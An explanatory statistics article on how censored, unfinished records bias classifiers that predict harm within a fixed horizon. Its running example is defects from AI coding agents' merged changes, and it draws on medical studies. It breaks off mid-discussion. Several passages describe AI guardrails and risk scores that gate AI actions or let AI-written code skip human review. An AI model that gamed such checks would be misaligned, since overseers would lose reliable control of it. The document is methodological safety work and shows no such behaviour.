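# Predicting harm within a fixed time from unfinished records: censoring bias and inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting

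## What is a classifier for harm within a fixed time, and when is its label unknown?

A classifier for harm within a fixed time is a statistical model that takes a description of an action and returns the probability that the action will cause harm within a set period. It learns from records of past actions. Each record needs a label, 1 if harm occurred within the period and 0 if it did not. For many records the label is unknown because observation stopped before the period ended and no harm had been seen by then. Medical statisticians have long had the same problem with patients who join a study late or leave it early, and they address it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with the time until an event.

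A coding agent is an AI system that writes changes to a software project and merges them into its main version. In this example, harm means a defect that developers trace to one of the agent's changes within 90 days of the merge. Developers usually trace defects with the SZZ algorithm, which starts from a commit (a saved change) that fixes a bug and works back to the commit that introduced it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) applied SZZ to agent and human changes and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs slightly less often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted follow-up fixes instead and found that the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes. So the definition of harm needs settling before modelling starts. SZZ also makes mistakes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed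 Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier work in which using a different method to compare file versions changed SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug-fixing commits. The discussion below covers only missing labels, which are a separate problem from wrong ones.

The 90-day period is a compromise, because many defects are discovered after it ends and the classifier's output does not cover them. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that developers took from one day to over 11 years to discover a defect, with medians typically near 90 days or below.

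Such a classifier could be used to judge an action before anyone takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a guardrail that runs alongside an AI system, estimates an upper bound on the probability that a candidate action leads to harm, and rejects the action if the bound is too high. They treat harm as a yes-or-no event and leave the process for supplying data about it to future work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", built to predict and not to act, for the guardrail's role. The newest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that withholds its output when the predicted log-odds of harm exceed those for abstaining by more than a set amount. All of these would approximate a Bayesian posterior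 over theories of the world. A classifier trained on past records is a simpler way to get a number for the same decision.

Meta already uses a similar classifier. It is a risk score trained on past code changes that had caused severe faults (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*). The baseline regression caught 27.9% of those faults while holding back the riskiest 10% of changes. By 2026, Meta was using the score as one of several checks that let AI-written changes go in without a human reviewer (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*).

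### Event time, censoring time and horizon

Each training example is one action, with features x. For the coding agent, these might be the size of the change, the files it touches and the name of the agent. The event time T is the time from the action to the harm it causes, and T is infinite if the action never causes harm. The censoring time C is the time from the action to the end of its observation. Each record holds the observed time, min(T, C), and a status indicator for whether the harm or the end of observation came first. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up, with Y in place of T.

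The horizon τ is the fixed time within which harm counts, here 90 days. The classifier should output the risk at the horizon:

F(τ|x) = P(T ≤ τ | x)

A change whose first defect appears on day 91 has label 0, as does a change that never causes a defect. The formula does not include C, because the risk that a change breaks something within 90 days does not depend on how long the change was observed. The available labels, however, do depend on how long each change was observed.

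Suppose an analyst extracts the data on 30 June. Six invented records cover the possibilities:

| Merged | What the record holds | Observed time (days) | Label at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | defect on day 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 June | defect on day 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 January | defect on day 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 1 February | no defect by 30 June | 149 | 0 |
| 21 May | no defect by 30 June | 40 | unknown |
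| 15 January | no defect by day 50, when the repository went private | 50 | unknown |

The label is 1 if harm occurred before τ, and 0 if observation reached τ without harm, even if harm occurred later. The label is unknown only if observation ended before τ with no harm observed. Such a record is an undetermined case.

The agent merged the change of 10 June only 20 days before extraction, but its label is certain because the defect has already appeared. A change gets a 1 as soon as a defect appears within the 90 days, and a 0 only on day 90 if none has. Researchers who predict software defects call the wait for a label verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022), a method that learns from commits as they come in, describes a commit as getting its label early if somebody soon finds a defect, and otherwise at the end of a waiting time. *KG-Commit* (2026), another such method, leaves a gap and does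 not use the labels of the most recent commits, defective or not.

An undetermined case still carries information, namely that T is greater than C. For a change that was clean up to day c, the remaining risk is

P(T ≤ τ | T > c, x) = (F(τ|x) − F(c|x)) / (1 − F(c|x))

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a verified fix within 30 days of the merge and found one for 4.5% of the 4,505 agent changes with a complete 30-day record. About half of the fixes came in the first week, so a change with no fix after a week had a remaining risk of roughly (4.5 − 2.25) / (100 − 2.25), or 2.3%, about half its initial risk. If the record ends at one week, both dropping it and labeling it 0 bias the classifier, because dropping it discards the evidence that the risk fell and labeling it 0 ignores the risk that remains.

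### Why observation ends

In the simplest case, called administrative censoring, observation ends on the date the data are extracted. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed lines of code from the merge until someone modified them or until 31 December 2025, and every line still unmodified on that day was censored. Under administrative censoring, C is the extraction date minus the date of the action, so the analyst knows it for every action, including harmful ones. The change of 10 January in the table has C = 171 days, although its defect came on day 20.

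Administrative censoring can affect a large part of a dataset. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started with 6,774 merged agent changes, but 2,269 of them had less than 30 days on record, including 67 of the 130 from Claude Code. They excluded these changes by merge date alone, whether or not a fix had already appeared, so every remaining change had complete potential follow-up, meaning that it was merged at least τ before the end of the data.

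Loss of observation, as when somebody deletes the logs or a customer leaves and takes the data along, is harder to handle because the analyst learns C only for the actions that were lost. If a defect on day 20 closes the record, nobody knows when observation would otherwise have stopped. *Will It Survive?* lost two repositories this way, one because it was no longer public and the other because its history had been rewritten. Medical data usually mix the two kinds of censoring. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* is motivated by organ transplants, where patients enter the study at different times and some leave before it ends.

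When a system is retired, the label depends on whether the system can still cause harm. If its effects continue after its logs stop, for example through data it exported, harm can still occur and the record is censored as usual. If retirement permanently removes the code and prevents further harm, an action with no recorded harm up to then has the label 0. Statisticians call such an exit a competing event. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) studied how long lines of code last before deletion and, at one stage, mistakenly treated rewritten lines as censored. The paper reports that the result "describes a world in which no line is ever rewritten".

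### What the corrections need to assume

The censoring survival function G(t|x) is the probability that an action with features x is still under observation at time t. G never increases with t, so late harms go unobserved more often than early ones. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* notes that, in medical data, leaving out censored patients over-represents those with short event times. Weighting, one of the main ways to correct this bias, uses G.

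Conditionally independent censoring is the assumption that, among actions with the same x, the time C when observation ends is independent of the time T when harm would occur. The assumption fails if a customer leaves because the agent's changes keep breaking things, since a short C then goes with a short T. An extraction date can also violate it, even though no defect can move the date. C then depends entirely on when the agent acted, and agents change from month to month. If a new version arrives in May, the short records from June all come from that version, so C is informative about T unless x includes the version.

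Positivity requires G(τ|x) to be above zero for every x, so that some actions of each kind stay under observation up to the horizon. It can fail when an agent is released shortly before the data end. The agent changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied run to 30 July 2025, and OpenAI released its agent Codex in mid-May 2025. With a 90-day horizon, no Codex change made after the release could have a full record without harm, although Codex was the largest group, with 2,834 changes. Longer observation solves this problem. Rahman and colleagues went back to the repositories behind the same collection of data, and by the end of December every line had been observed for at least five months.

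### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate, from censored data, the share of actions still free of harm at each time. At each time t_j on which harm occurs, let n_j be the number of actions that are still under observation and harmless just before, and d_j the number that cause harm then. The estimate multiplies the shares that come through:

S(t) = product over all t_j ≤ t of (1 − d_j / n_j)

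The estimated risk at the horizon is 1 − S(τ). In an example with ten changes, one shows a defect on day 10, three are no longer observed after day 30, one shows a defect on day 45, and five remain free of defects past day 90.

| Day | Under observation and clean just before | Defects | Observation ends | Share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 30 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
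| 45 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 × 5/6 = 0.75 |
| 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The estimated 90-day risk is 25%. The three undetermined cases count among those at risk up to day 30 and then drop out of the denominator. Of the six changes that stayed under observation after day 30, one showed a defect, so in effect each of the three missing changes receives a one-in-six chance of a later defect. Together that makes half a defect, and 2.5 out of 10 is 25%. (Counting the three as harmless would give 20%, and dropping them 29%.)

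The same calculation gives G if we swap the two kinds of exit, so that the end of observation is the event and a defect cuts the record short. On day 30, three out of nine leave, so G(90) is 6/9, or about 0.67.

Studies of agent code routinely use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) applied it to lines of code in 182 repositories, censoring lines that still survived when the study window ended. The plain estimator does not use x, so it requires censoring to be independent of harm across all actions pooled together, which can fail. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues computed the 30-day rate of verified fixes in two ways, both with a cut-off on 28 June 2025. The rate was 3.68% among agent changes with a full 30 days on record. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which also used the shorter records of more recent changes, gave 4.5%. If risk did not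 depend on merge date, the two rates should differ only by chance. Chance may explain some of the gap, but a shift in the mix of agents probably explains more. Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%, and its changes could only date from the last weeks before the cut-off. Estimating a separate curve for each agent would remove the dependence caused by this shift.

### Calibration and discrimination

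A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the code changes given a 0.8 probability of being defective turn out to be defective. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three defect predictors on two datasets and found average gaps of 2% to 35% between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

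Discrimination is how well the classifier ranks harmful actions above harmless ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful action gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A threshold on predicted risk needs calibrated predictions, even if the classifier discriminates well. Suppose blocking a harmless change wastes one day of work and letting a defect through wastes twenty. Blocking then wastes less work on average when the risk is above about 5%. A classifier that ranks every change perfectly by risk but reports half the true risk has the same AUROC as a calibrated one, yet it passes a change with a true risk of 8% because it scores that change at 4%. Meta avoids this problem by setting its thresholds as percentiles, which require only a correct ranking. In the set-up that Adams and colleagues describe, an AI-written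 change can usually skip human review only if it is among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from a source with a good record. But a percentile does not limit the risk itself. If all changes became twice as dangerous and kept their order, the safest 20% would still qualify. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues compares predicted risk with a fixed limit, so its decisions depend directly on calibration.

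## What happens when unfinished cases are dropped or counted as harmless?

An ordinary classifier needs a 0 or a 1 for every action it trains on. Two common shortcuts for undetermined cases are to label them 0, as if they had turned out harmless, and to delete them. Labeling them 0 makes the predicted risk too low. Deleting them makes it too high, even if observation ends completely at random.

Unfinished records can be the majority. In *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014) wanted to use records from an American health care system to predict whether patients would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. For 71% of the patients, the record was too short to determine whether this had happened.

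### An example with 1,000 actions

Suppose a coding agent has made 1,000 changes with the same features x. Half of the records, chosen at random, cover 30 days, and the other half cover 90. Of all changes, 10% cause harm by day 30 and another 10% between day 30 and day 90, so the true 90-day risk is 20%.

| | Observed for 30 days | Observed for 90 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
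| Harm seen (label 1) | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| No harm by day 90 (label 0) | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Undetermined | 450 | 0 | 450 |

Counting the 450 undetermined cases as harmless gives an estimated risk of 150/1,000, or 15%, while dropping them gives 150/550, or 27.3%.

Of the 450 undetermined changes, 50 (11.1%) will cause harm between day 30 and day 90. Counting them all as harmless sets that rate to zero. Dropping them amounts to assuming that they cause harm at the same rate as the 550 changes with known labels, which is 27.3%. But those 550 are a skewed sample, because they include the 50 short records with an early defect and exclude the 450 short records without one.

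### Counting undetermined cases as harmless

With this shortcut, an action gets the label 1 only if harm comes by τ and before observation ends. Consider an action that causes harm at time u. Under conditionally independent censoring, the probability that it is still under observation at that moment is G(u|x), the same as for any other action with features x. Summing over all harm times up to the horizon gives the share of actions labeled 1:

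P(T ≤ τ, T ≤ C | x) = ∫₀^τ G(u|x) dF(u|x)

Here dF(u|x) is the share of actions whose harm occurs at time u. Because G is a probability, the integral never exceeds F(τ|x). In the example, G is 1 up to day 30 and 0.5 afterward, so the integral is 1 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. More data will not remove this bias, because a flexible classifier trained on these labels converges to the integral rather than to F(τ|x).

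Dividing the integral by F(τ|x) gives m(x), the probability that harm is seen, given that it happens by the horizon. The shortcut therefore multiplies the true risk by m(x), which is 0.75 in the example.

The same problem is well known in online advertising, where researchers predict whether a click on an advertisement will lead to a purchase. A recent click is labelled 0 until the purchase comes. Papers on delayed feedback, such as *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025), call this label a fake negative when the purchase comes after the data were collected. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) derives the same product of true rate and probability of being seen, and concludes that a model trained on such labels tends to predict too low a rate. In its data from the advertising company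 Criteo, about half of the purchases came more than a day after the click, and 13% came more than two weeks after. So m is only about 0.5 for clicks that are one day old.

Software security researchers commonly do something similar, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*. They treat every commit with no link to a known vulnerability as safe, including a commit from last week whose vulnerability nobody has found yet.

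The shortcut causes larger errors when the number of actions is growing, because recent records then make up more of the data. In three years of data, about 8% of records are less than 90 days old if the volume is constant, and about 43% are if it grows tenfold a year. Growth on that scale is realistic for code. Tran and colleagues report that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026.

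### Dropping undetermined cases

Dropping leaves the harmful labels as they were, so their share of all actions is still the integral above. A label of 0 now requires two things: no harm by τ, and observation that lasts until τ. Under conditionally independent censoring, the probability of both is (1 − F(τ|x)) G(τ|x). Among the actions that remain, the share with label 1 is

∫₀^τ G(u|x) dF(u|x) / [ ∫₀^τ G(u|x) dF(u|x) + (1 − F(τ|x)) G(τ|x) ]

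In the example, this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.15/0.55, or 27.3%. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, derived the formula by finding the prediction that minimizes a classifier's expected loss after censored cases are removed. They showed that such a classifier never overestimates the probability of surviving, so it never underestimates the risk.

G never increases with time, so G(u|x) is at least G(τ|x) for every u up to τ, and the integral is at least F(τ|x) G(τ|x). Replacing the integral with this lower bound cannot raise the fraction. G(τ|x) then cancels, leaving F(τ|x), so the original fraction is at least F(τ|x). They are equal only if G has the same value at every time when harm occurs as it has at τ, as it would if all losses of observation happened right after the action, before any harm could.

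The size of the error is easier to see in odds, the risk divided by one minus the risk. Dropping unfinished cases multiplies the true odds by m(x)/G(τ|x), where m(x) is the chance that a harmful action gets its label and G(τ|x) is the chance that a harmless one does. In the example, this factor is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

The two shortcuts cause opposite mistakes at a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, as in the earlier example, and the observation pattern is the same as above, with half of the harm coming after day 30. If the analyst counted undetermined cases as harmless in training, a change with a true risk of 6% scores 4.5%, and the guardrail allows it. If the analyst dropped those cases, a change with a true risk of 4% scores 5.9%, and the guardrail blocks it.

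Some medical studies justify dropping unfinished cases by saying that censoring was random. *Assessment of Immunological Features in Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Prognosis Using Ensemble Learning* excluded the 19% of patients who had died of something else within five years, and stated that this "does not introduce bias, since time to censoring was random". Death from another cause is a competing event, however, so these patients have a known label of 0. *Accurate prediction of breast cancer survival through coherent voting networks* gave the same justification for removing patients whose records ended before five years without a death from the disease. Nearly all of these records ended early because the patients had joined the study late, and the paper argued that the date of joining was independent of everything else about them.

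This defense fails because the length of observation is also random in the example of 1,000 changes, yet dropping the unfinished cases still gives 27.3% instead of 20%. A random joining date would justify removing all late joiners, including those who had already died, but the breast cancer study removed only the survivors. In the example, removing all 500 short records gives 100/500, or 20%.

Dropping unfinished cases causes selection bias because the label itself affects whether the analyst knows it, since a 1 can arrive early and a 0 only at the horizon. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two situations. If neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the label or the model, an estimate from the labels received so far is only out of date. If either does, the estimate has selection bias. *A jackknife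 approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* explains the bias in terms of probability: the actions with known labels are those with C ≥ min(T, τ), and their event times have a different distribution from those of all actions, even when T and C are independent given x.

Unfinished cases can also be dropped unintentionally. *IRJIT* learns from each commit as soon as the commit has a label, so its examples from the latest waiting period include defective commits but no clean ones. IRJIT classifies a commit by its similarity to past ones, so a commit that resembles very recent work can match only defective examples from that period. Each clean commit is missing only until its waiting period ends, but the newest clean commits are always missing.

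Both formulas rely on conditionally independent censoring. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate survival models, describes this as the usual assumption of modern survival analysis and calls purely random censoring rarely justifiable in practice. If the assumption fails, counting undetermined cases as harmless still cannot overstate the risk, because it only changes 1s to 0s. Dropping them can then overstate or understate it. Suppose customers tend to leave just before a defect surfaces, so that 300 of the 450 undetermined changes go on to cause harm. The true risk is then 450/1,000, or 45%, but dropping the undetermined changes gives 27.3%.

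### When the riskier kind looks safer

If m(x) and G(τ|x) are the same for every x, both shortcuts leave the ranking intact. Counting unfinished cases as harmless multiplies every risk by the same factor, and dropping them multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The probabilities are wrong, but AUROC is unaffected because it measures only ranking. *Literature‐informed ensemble machine learning for three‐year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction* left 1,895 patients (10.1%) out of its binary classifiers because their observation had ended before 36 months without an event. In a check on the effect of censoring, it reported that AUROC hardly changed when censored patients were excluded (0.859 against 0.852). This is evidence only about the ranking, and the predicted risks could still be too high.

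The ranking can be wrong when different kinds of action cause harm at different speeds. Suppose changes of kind A cause harm in 20% of cases, always by day 30, because they break something people use every day. Changes of kind B cause harm in 24% of cases, but only 4% of all kind B changes cause harm by day 30, because the code they affect runs only at the end of a quarter. There are 1,000 changes of each kind. A random half of each kind have 30-day records, and the rest have 90-day records.

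| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| True 90-day risk | 20% | 24% |
| Harm by day 30 | 20% | 4% |
| Harm seen | 200 | 40 + 100 = 140 |
| No harm by day 90 | 400 | 380 |
| Undetermined cases counted as harmless | 200/1,000 = 20% | 140/1,000 = 14% |
| Undetermined cases dropped | 200/600 = 33.3% | 140/520 = 26.9% |

Both shortcuts make kind B look safer than kind A, although B is riskier. The observation pattern is the same for both kinds, so the reversal comes entirely from when the harm occurs. All of A's harm occurs while every record is still running, but most of B's occurs when only half of the records are. In the formulas, m is 1 for A and 0.58 for B.

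Rescaling the classifier's output without changing the order of cases cannot fix this, because the order itself is wrong. A percentile-based rule like Meta's depends on that order, so here it would let B through before A.

Differences in timing are common in the fields that have measured them. Yasui and colleagues plotted the delay between click and purchase for several advertising campaigns, and both the average delay and the daily pattern differed between campaigns. An analyst can look for similar differences in AI actions by comparing how quickly harm appears after each kind of action.

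### A model version released 30 days ago

The two shortcuts' estimates differ most for a new kind of action. Suppose the agent's developer released a new version 30 days ago, and it made 500 changes on its first day. So far, 50 have caused harm and the other 450 are undetermined. Dropping those 450 leaves only the 50 harmful changes, so the estimated risk is 50/50, or 100%. Counting them as harmless gives 50/500, or 10%.

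No change by the new version can have the label 0 yet. In the formula for dropping, G(τ|x) is zero, the second term of the denominator disappears, and the fraction is 1 whatever the true risk. Positivity has failed, and the data cannot settle what happens between day 30 and day 90. They are compatible with any 90-day risk from 10% up to 100%. (If the 500 changes had been spread over the month, even the 10% would understate the 30-day risk, because most of them would have been under observation for less than 30 days.)

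Adding 500 changes by the old version, all with 90-day records and 100 of which caused harm, gives the same totals as the first example: 1,000 changes, 150 harms seen, 400 labels of 0 and 450 undetermined cases. A classifier trained after dropping the undetermined cases predicts 27.3% for every change if x does not include the version. If x includes it, the classifier correctly predicts 20% for the old version but predicts 100% for the new one, so the more informative features concentrate all the error on the new version.

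Kvamme and Borgan proved that when the features reveal the censoring time, the classifier converges to the true risk for an action whose observation lasts past the horizon and to 100% for one whose observation ends earlier. They also showed this in a simulation with 10,000 training cases that all had the same true survival curve. A neural network with no information about censoring times underestimated survival throughout. A second network had a feature that revealed when each case would be censored, and its predicted survival followed the true curve fairly well up to that time, then fell to zero.

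Kvamme and Borgan call this simulation a worst case and think such extreme results are unlikely in real data. But for AI agents, a version number is an obvious feature to include, and it narrows down the date of the action. Other features that change over time, such as the name of a tool the agent began using last month, can also narrow it down. Leaving out the version doesn't reliably solve the problem, because censoring may then no longer be conditionally independent.

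Counting undetermined cases as harmless biases risk estimates downward. The new version scores 10% and the old one 20%, so the new version appears to have halved the risk, but two equally dangerous versions would produce the same numbers. Every new version would look like an improvement for its first few months.

Loh (2025), in *Limitations of Binary Classification for Long-Horizon Diagnosis Prediction*, used the health records of children born from 2014 on and found that binary classifiers trained to predict recorded diagnoses gave lower probabilities to children whose records had ended earlier. The link was strongest for autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which doctors diagnosed at average ages of 3.75 and 6.22 years. The other two conditions, repeated ear infections and food allergy, were diagnosed at an average age of about two years or less, so fewer diagnoses were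 still to come when a record ended.

### Splitting each undetermined case in two

A third shortcut keeps every undetermined case but enters it twice, once as harmful and once as harmless, with weights that add up to 1. The harmful copy of a case that was clean up to day c gets the average remaining risk as its weight:

w(c) = (F̄(τ) − F̄(c)) / (1 − F̄(c))

The analyst reads F̄, the average risk across all actions, from a single Kaplan–Meier curve. The idea goes back to *Machine learning for survival analysis*, a study of prostate cancer recurrence that assigned a distribution of outcomes to patients with short records and no recurrence. The approach is appealing because most classification software accepts weighted examples.

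Splitting gives the correct estimate if all actions have the same features. In the first example, w(30) is 0.10/0.90, or one ninth, so the 450 undetermined changes add 50 harms to the 150 already seen. The estimate is then 200/1,000, or 20%, which matches the true rate.

Splitting undetermined cases fails when actions differ in their remaining risk. For kinds A and B together, the average risk is 12% by day 30 and 22% by day 90, so every undetermined case gets a harmful copy with a weight of 0.10/0.88, or 11.4%. But a change that has caused no harm by day 30 has no remaining risk if it is kind A and a 20.8% remaining risk if it is kind B. Splitting gives estimated risks of 24.5% for A and 19.5% for B. These average to the correct 22%, but both estimates are wrong and their order is still reversed.

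Splitting pulls the estimates for different kinds of change toward the average, even if harm comes equally fast for all of them. Suppose one kind has a 90-day risk of 40% and another has a risk of 4%, and half of the harm in each occurs by day 30. With the same observation pattern and equal numbers of each kind, splitting gives estimates of 34.9% and 9.1%. The estimate for the safer kind is above the 5% threshold, so the guardrail would block changes that should go through.

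Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call the method "provably biased and inconsistent" because its weights do not properly account for the features. "Inconsistent" means that the error remains no matter how much data the analyst collects. Here, more data would bring the weight closer to 11.4%, which is correct for the two kinds combined but not for either one separately.

Other methods have the same weakness in a different form. In *Enhancing SVM for survival data using local invariances and weighting*, Sanz, Reverter and Valim proposed weights for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary, and they too took the remaining risk from the whole group's Kaplan–Meier curve. Their proposal improves on an earlier rule, which set a censored case's probability of being event-free to the fraction of the follow-up period it had completed. Under that rule, a change that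 is clean after 30 of 90 days would have a two-thirds chance of causing harm, and the estimate in the first example would be 45%.

In practice, splitting can still do better than labeling every undetermined case 0. *Learning Bayesian networks from survival data using weighting censored instances* (Štajduhar and Dalbelo Bašić, 2010) compared the two methods on simulated data and a clinical dataset, using models that represent how variables depend on one another. Splitting performed best at intermediate levels of censoring, but the structures the models learned did not differ significantly between the methods at any level.

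Weighting each harmful copy by the remaining risk for its own features would fix this, but it requires F(τ|x), which the classifier is supposed to estimate. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting doesn't need F(τ|x) because its weights depend only on G.

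## How large is the error in real and simulated data?

The available measurements come from health records, not from AI actions. Health records are suitable because diagnoses are dated and the databases hold thousands or millions of patients. Here a patient corresponds to an action and a diagnosis to harm. The size of the error depends on how early the outcome occurs and how many records are short, so the figures would not apply to defects in code.

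### A simulation with complete outcomes

Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, predicted which patients treated for depression would have nausea within three years of their diagnosis. They drew 86,360 patients from an American database, and about three in five (52,325) lacked a full three years of observation. To get a dataset without unknown labels, they trained a model on the patients with full records and used it to estimate each remaining patient's probability of nausea. They then used that probability to randomly label the patient as having nausea or not. This produced 8,944 simulated cases of nausea, each with a date picked at random from the three years.

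The researchers set aside a quarter of the patients, with complete outcomes, as a test set. They deliberately cut short between 10% and 90% of the other 64,770 patients' records, ending each on a random day within the three years. They chose which records to cut either at random or by taking the sickest patients first, according to the Charlson index, a score that adds up a patient's serious illnesses.

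They then trained four models on what was left. Three were logistic regressions that differed only in their treatment of short records. One counted undetermined patients as free of nausea, one dropped only the undetermined patients, and one dropped everybody with a short record, including patients whose nausea had already appeared. The fourth was a Cox model, a survival model that can use short records as they are. The AUROCs on the complete test set were:

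| Records cut short | Undetermined counted as harmless | Only undetermined dropped | All short records dropped | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| 90%, at random | 0.685 | 0.679 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| 10%, sickest first | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.684 | 0.685 |
| 50%, sickest first | 0.677 | 0.607 | 0.676 | 0.681 |
| 90%, sickest first | 0.684 | 0.590 | 0.654 | 0.676 |

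How short records are handled hardly affects ranking when patients are lost at random, even if nine records in ten are short. When the sickest patients are lost first, dropping only the undetermined cases lowers AUROC to 0.590. The same classifier scored 0.916 on its own training data, so an analyst who prepared the test data in the same way would have thought it excellent.

The training score was high because all the very sick patients left in the training data had the label 1. Every shortened record ended before three years, so a very sick patient could remain only by having nausea first. Positivity had failed for these patients, as it did for the new agent version in the earlier example, and the classifier learned to predict nausea from serious illness. Reps and colleagues suggest that such a model in effect predicts the risk of having the outcome or leaving the data, but this is too strong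 if taken literally. With 90% random loss, that risk is above 90%, and the model's average prediction would be about half as large.

*A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* cites this study as part of its evidence that classifiers perform poorly when analysts treat censored cases as missing. The simulation supports that claim for discrimination only when loss to follow-up depends on illness.

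Reps and colleagues found that the models trained without any short records were generally well calibrated, while the other two logistic models were poorly calibrated once more than about 30% of records were short. The model that dropped only undetermined cases substantially overestimated the risk, and the one that counted those cases as harmless appeared to underestimate it "slightly".

"Slightly" is inaccurate when loss to follow-up is heavier. The paper gives enough patient counts to calculate the share of training data labelled 1 under each strategy, and a logistic regression's average prediction on its training data roughly matches that share. The true share was 15.6%.

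| Records cut short at random | Undetermined counted as harmless | Only undetermined dropped | All short records dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.8% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 10.9% | 20.5% | 15.2% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 46.8% | 15.6% |

At 90% loss, one shortcut more than halves the estimated risk and the other triples it. When the loss is random, dropping all short records avoids the bias, as in the example of 1,000 changes. But it leaves only a tenth of the data, which probably explains its lower AUROC of 0.664.

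### Is it safe to keep everyone?

Reps and colleagues recommend keeping patients with short records in the training data, which for an ordinary classifier means counting those whose outcome is undetermined as not having had it. They also recommend recalibrating the model if the true outcome rate is known, and testing it both with and without the patients who left early.

This is reasonable advice for choosing between two simple shortcuts when somebody needs only a ranking. But the case for it rests on AUROC, and the simulation shows how much AUROC can miss. In one version, the sickest half of the patients had short records. By the paper's counts, 17.8% of the sicker half and 13.4% of the healthier half had nausea within three years. Shortening the records and counting undetermined cases as harmless lowered the sicker half's labeled rate to 7.1% and left the healthier half's at 13.4%. The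 labels made the sicker half look safer, yet the classifier's AUROC was still 0.677, presumably because most of what predicts nausea has little to do with the Charlson index.

Recalibrating to the true overall rate would not fix this. If a classifier reproduced those two labeled rates and an analyst scaled up all its predictions until the average was right, the predicted risk would be 10.8% for the sicker half and 20.4% for the healthier half. The analyst would need the true rate within each group, which the short records obscure.

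The simulation also could hardly have produced a reversal like the one between kinds A and B, which depends on differences in timing. The 8,944 invented cases make up about two thirds of the nausea in the dataset, and their dates were unrelated to the patients' features. Only the remaining third could come earlier in some kinds of patient than in others. The paper acknowledges that its simulated results depend on how it filled in outcomes and on the uniform dates of loss, and it describes its tests on real data as more informative.

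Those tests covered 21 outcomes, from insomnia to stroke, in patients treated for depression. Roughly a fifth of the test patients lacked a full record at one year. At that horizon, the four strategies had similar AUROCs except for rare outcomes and outcomes that tend to end the record, such as sudden cardiac death. At three years, more than three fifths lacked a full record, and dropping only the undetermined cases did consistently worse.

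Tinnitus (ringing in the ears) is a typical case at three years. The classifier trained without undetermined cases had an AUROC of 0.764 on test data prepared the same way, but only 0.644 among patients with three full years on record. Counting undetermined cases as harmless gave 0.691 among those same patients, and the Cox model gave 0.695. (On a test set that included everybody, the gap between the two shortcuts was far wider, 0.538 against 0.701. That test counted undetermined patients as harmless too, so it favored the classifier trained on the same assumption.)

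Reps and colleagues measured only AUROC in the real data. They could not assess the Cox model's calibration even in the simulation, because their software did not supply the baseline rate needed to turn the model's output into a probability. The paper's finding that the Cox model was no better than logistic regression therefore applies only to ranking. A survival model might still have given much better probabilities, and better probabilities are the main reason to use one for a guardrail with a fixed limit on risk.

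### Errors in predicted cardiovascular risk

Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, predicted the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke for 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England. When they removed patients who had left before ten years without developing either disease, 0.45 million remained, so nearly nine in ten patients were undetermined cases.

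The researchers compared 19 models, including QRISK3, a survival model built on British health records. All 19 ranked patients about equally well, with a C statistic (the share of pairs ranked correctly, like AUROC) of around 0.87. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between prediction and outcome, were also similar, at about 0.03. But the models that counted patients with undetermined outcomes as free of disease predicted risks much lower than the observed rates after accounting for censoring.

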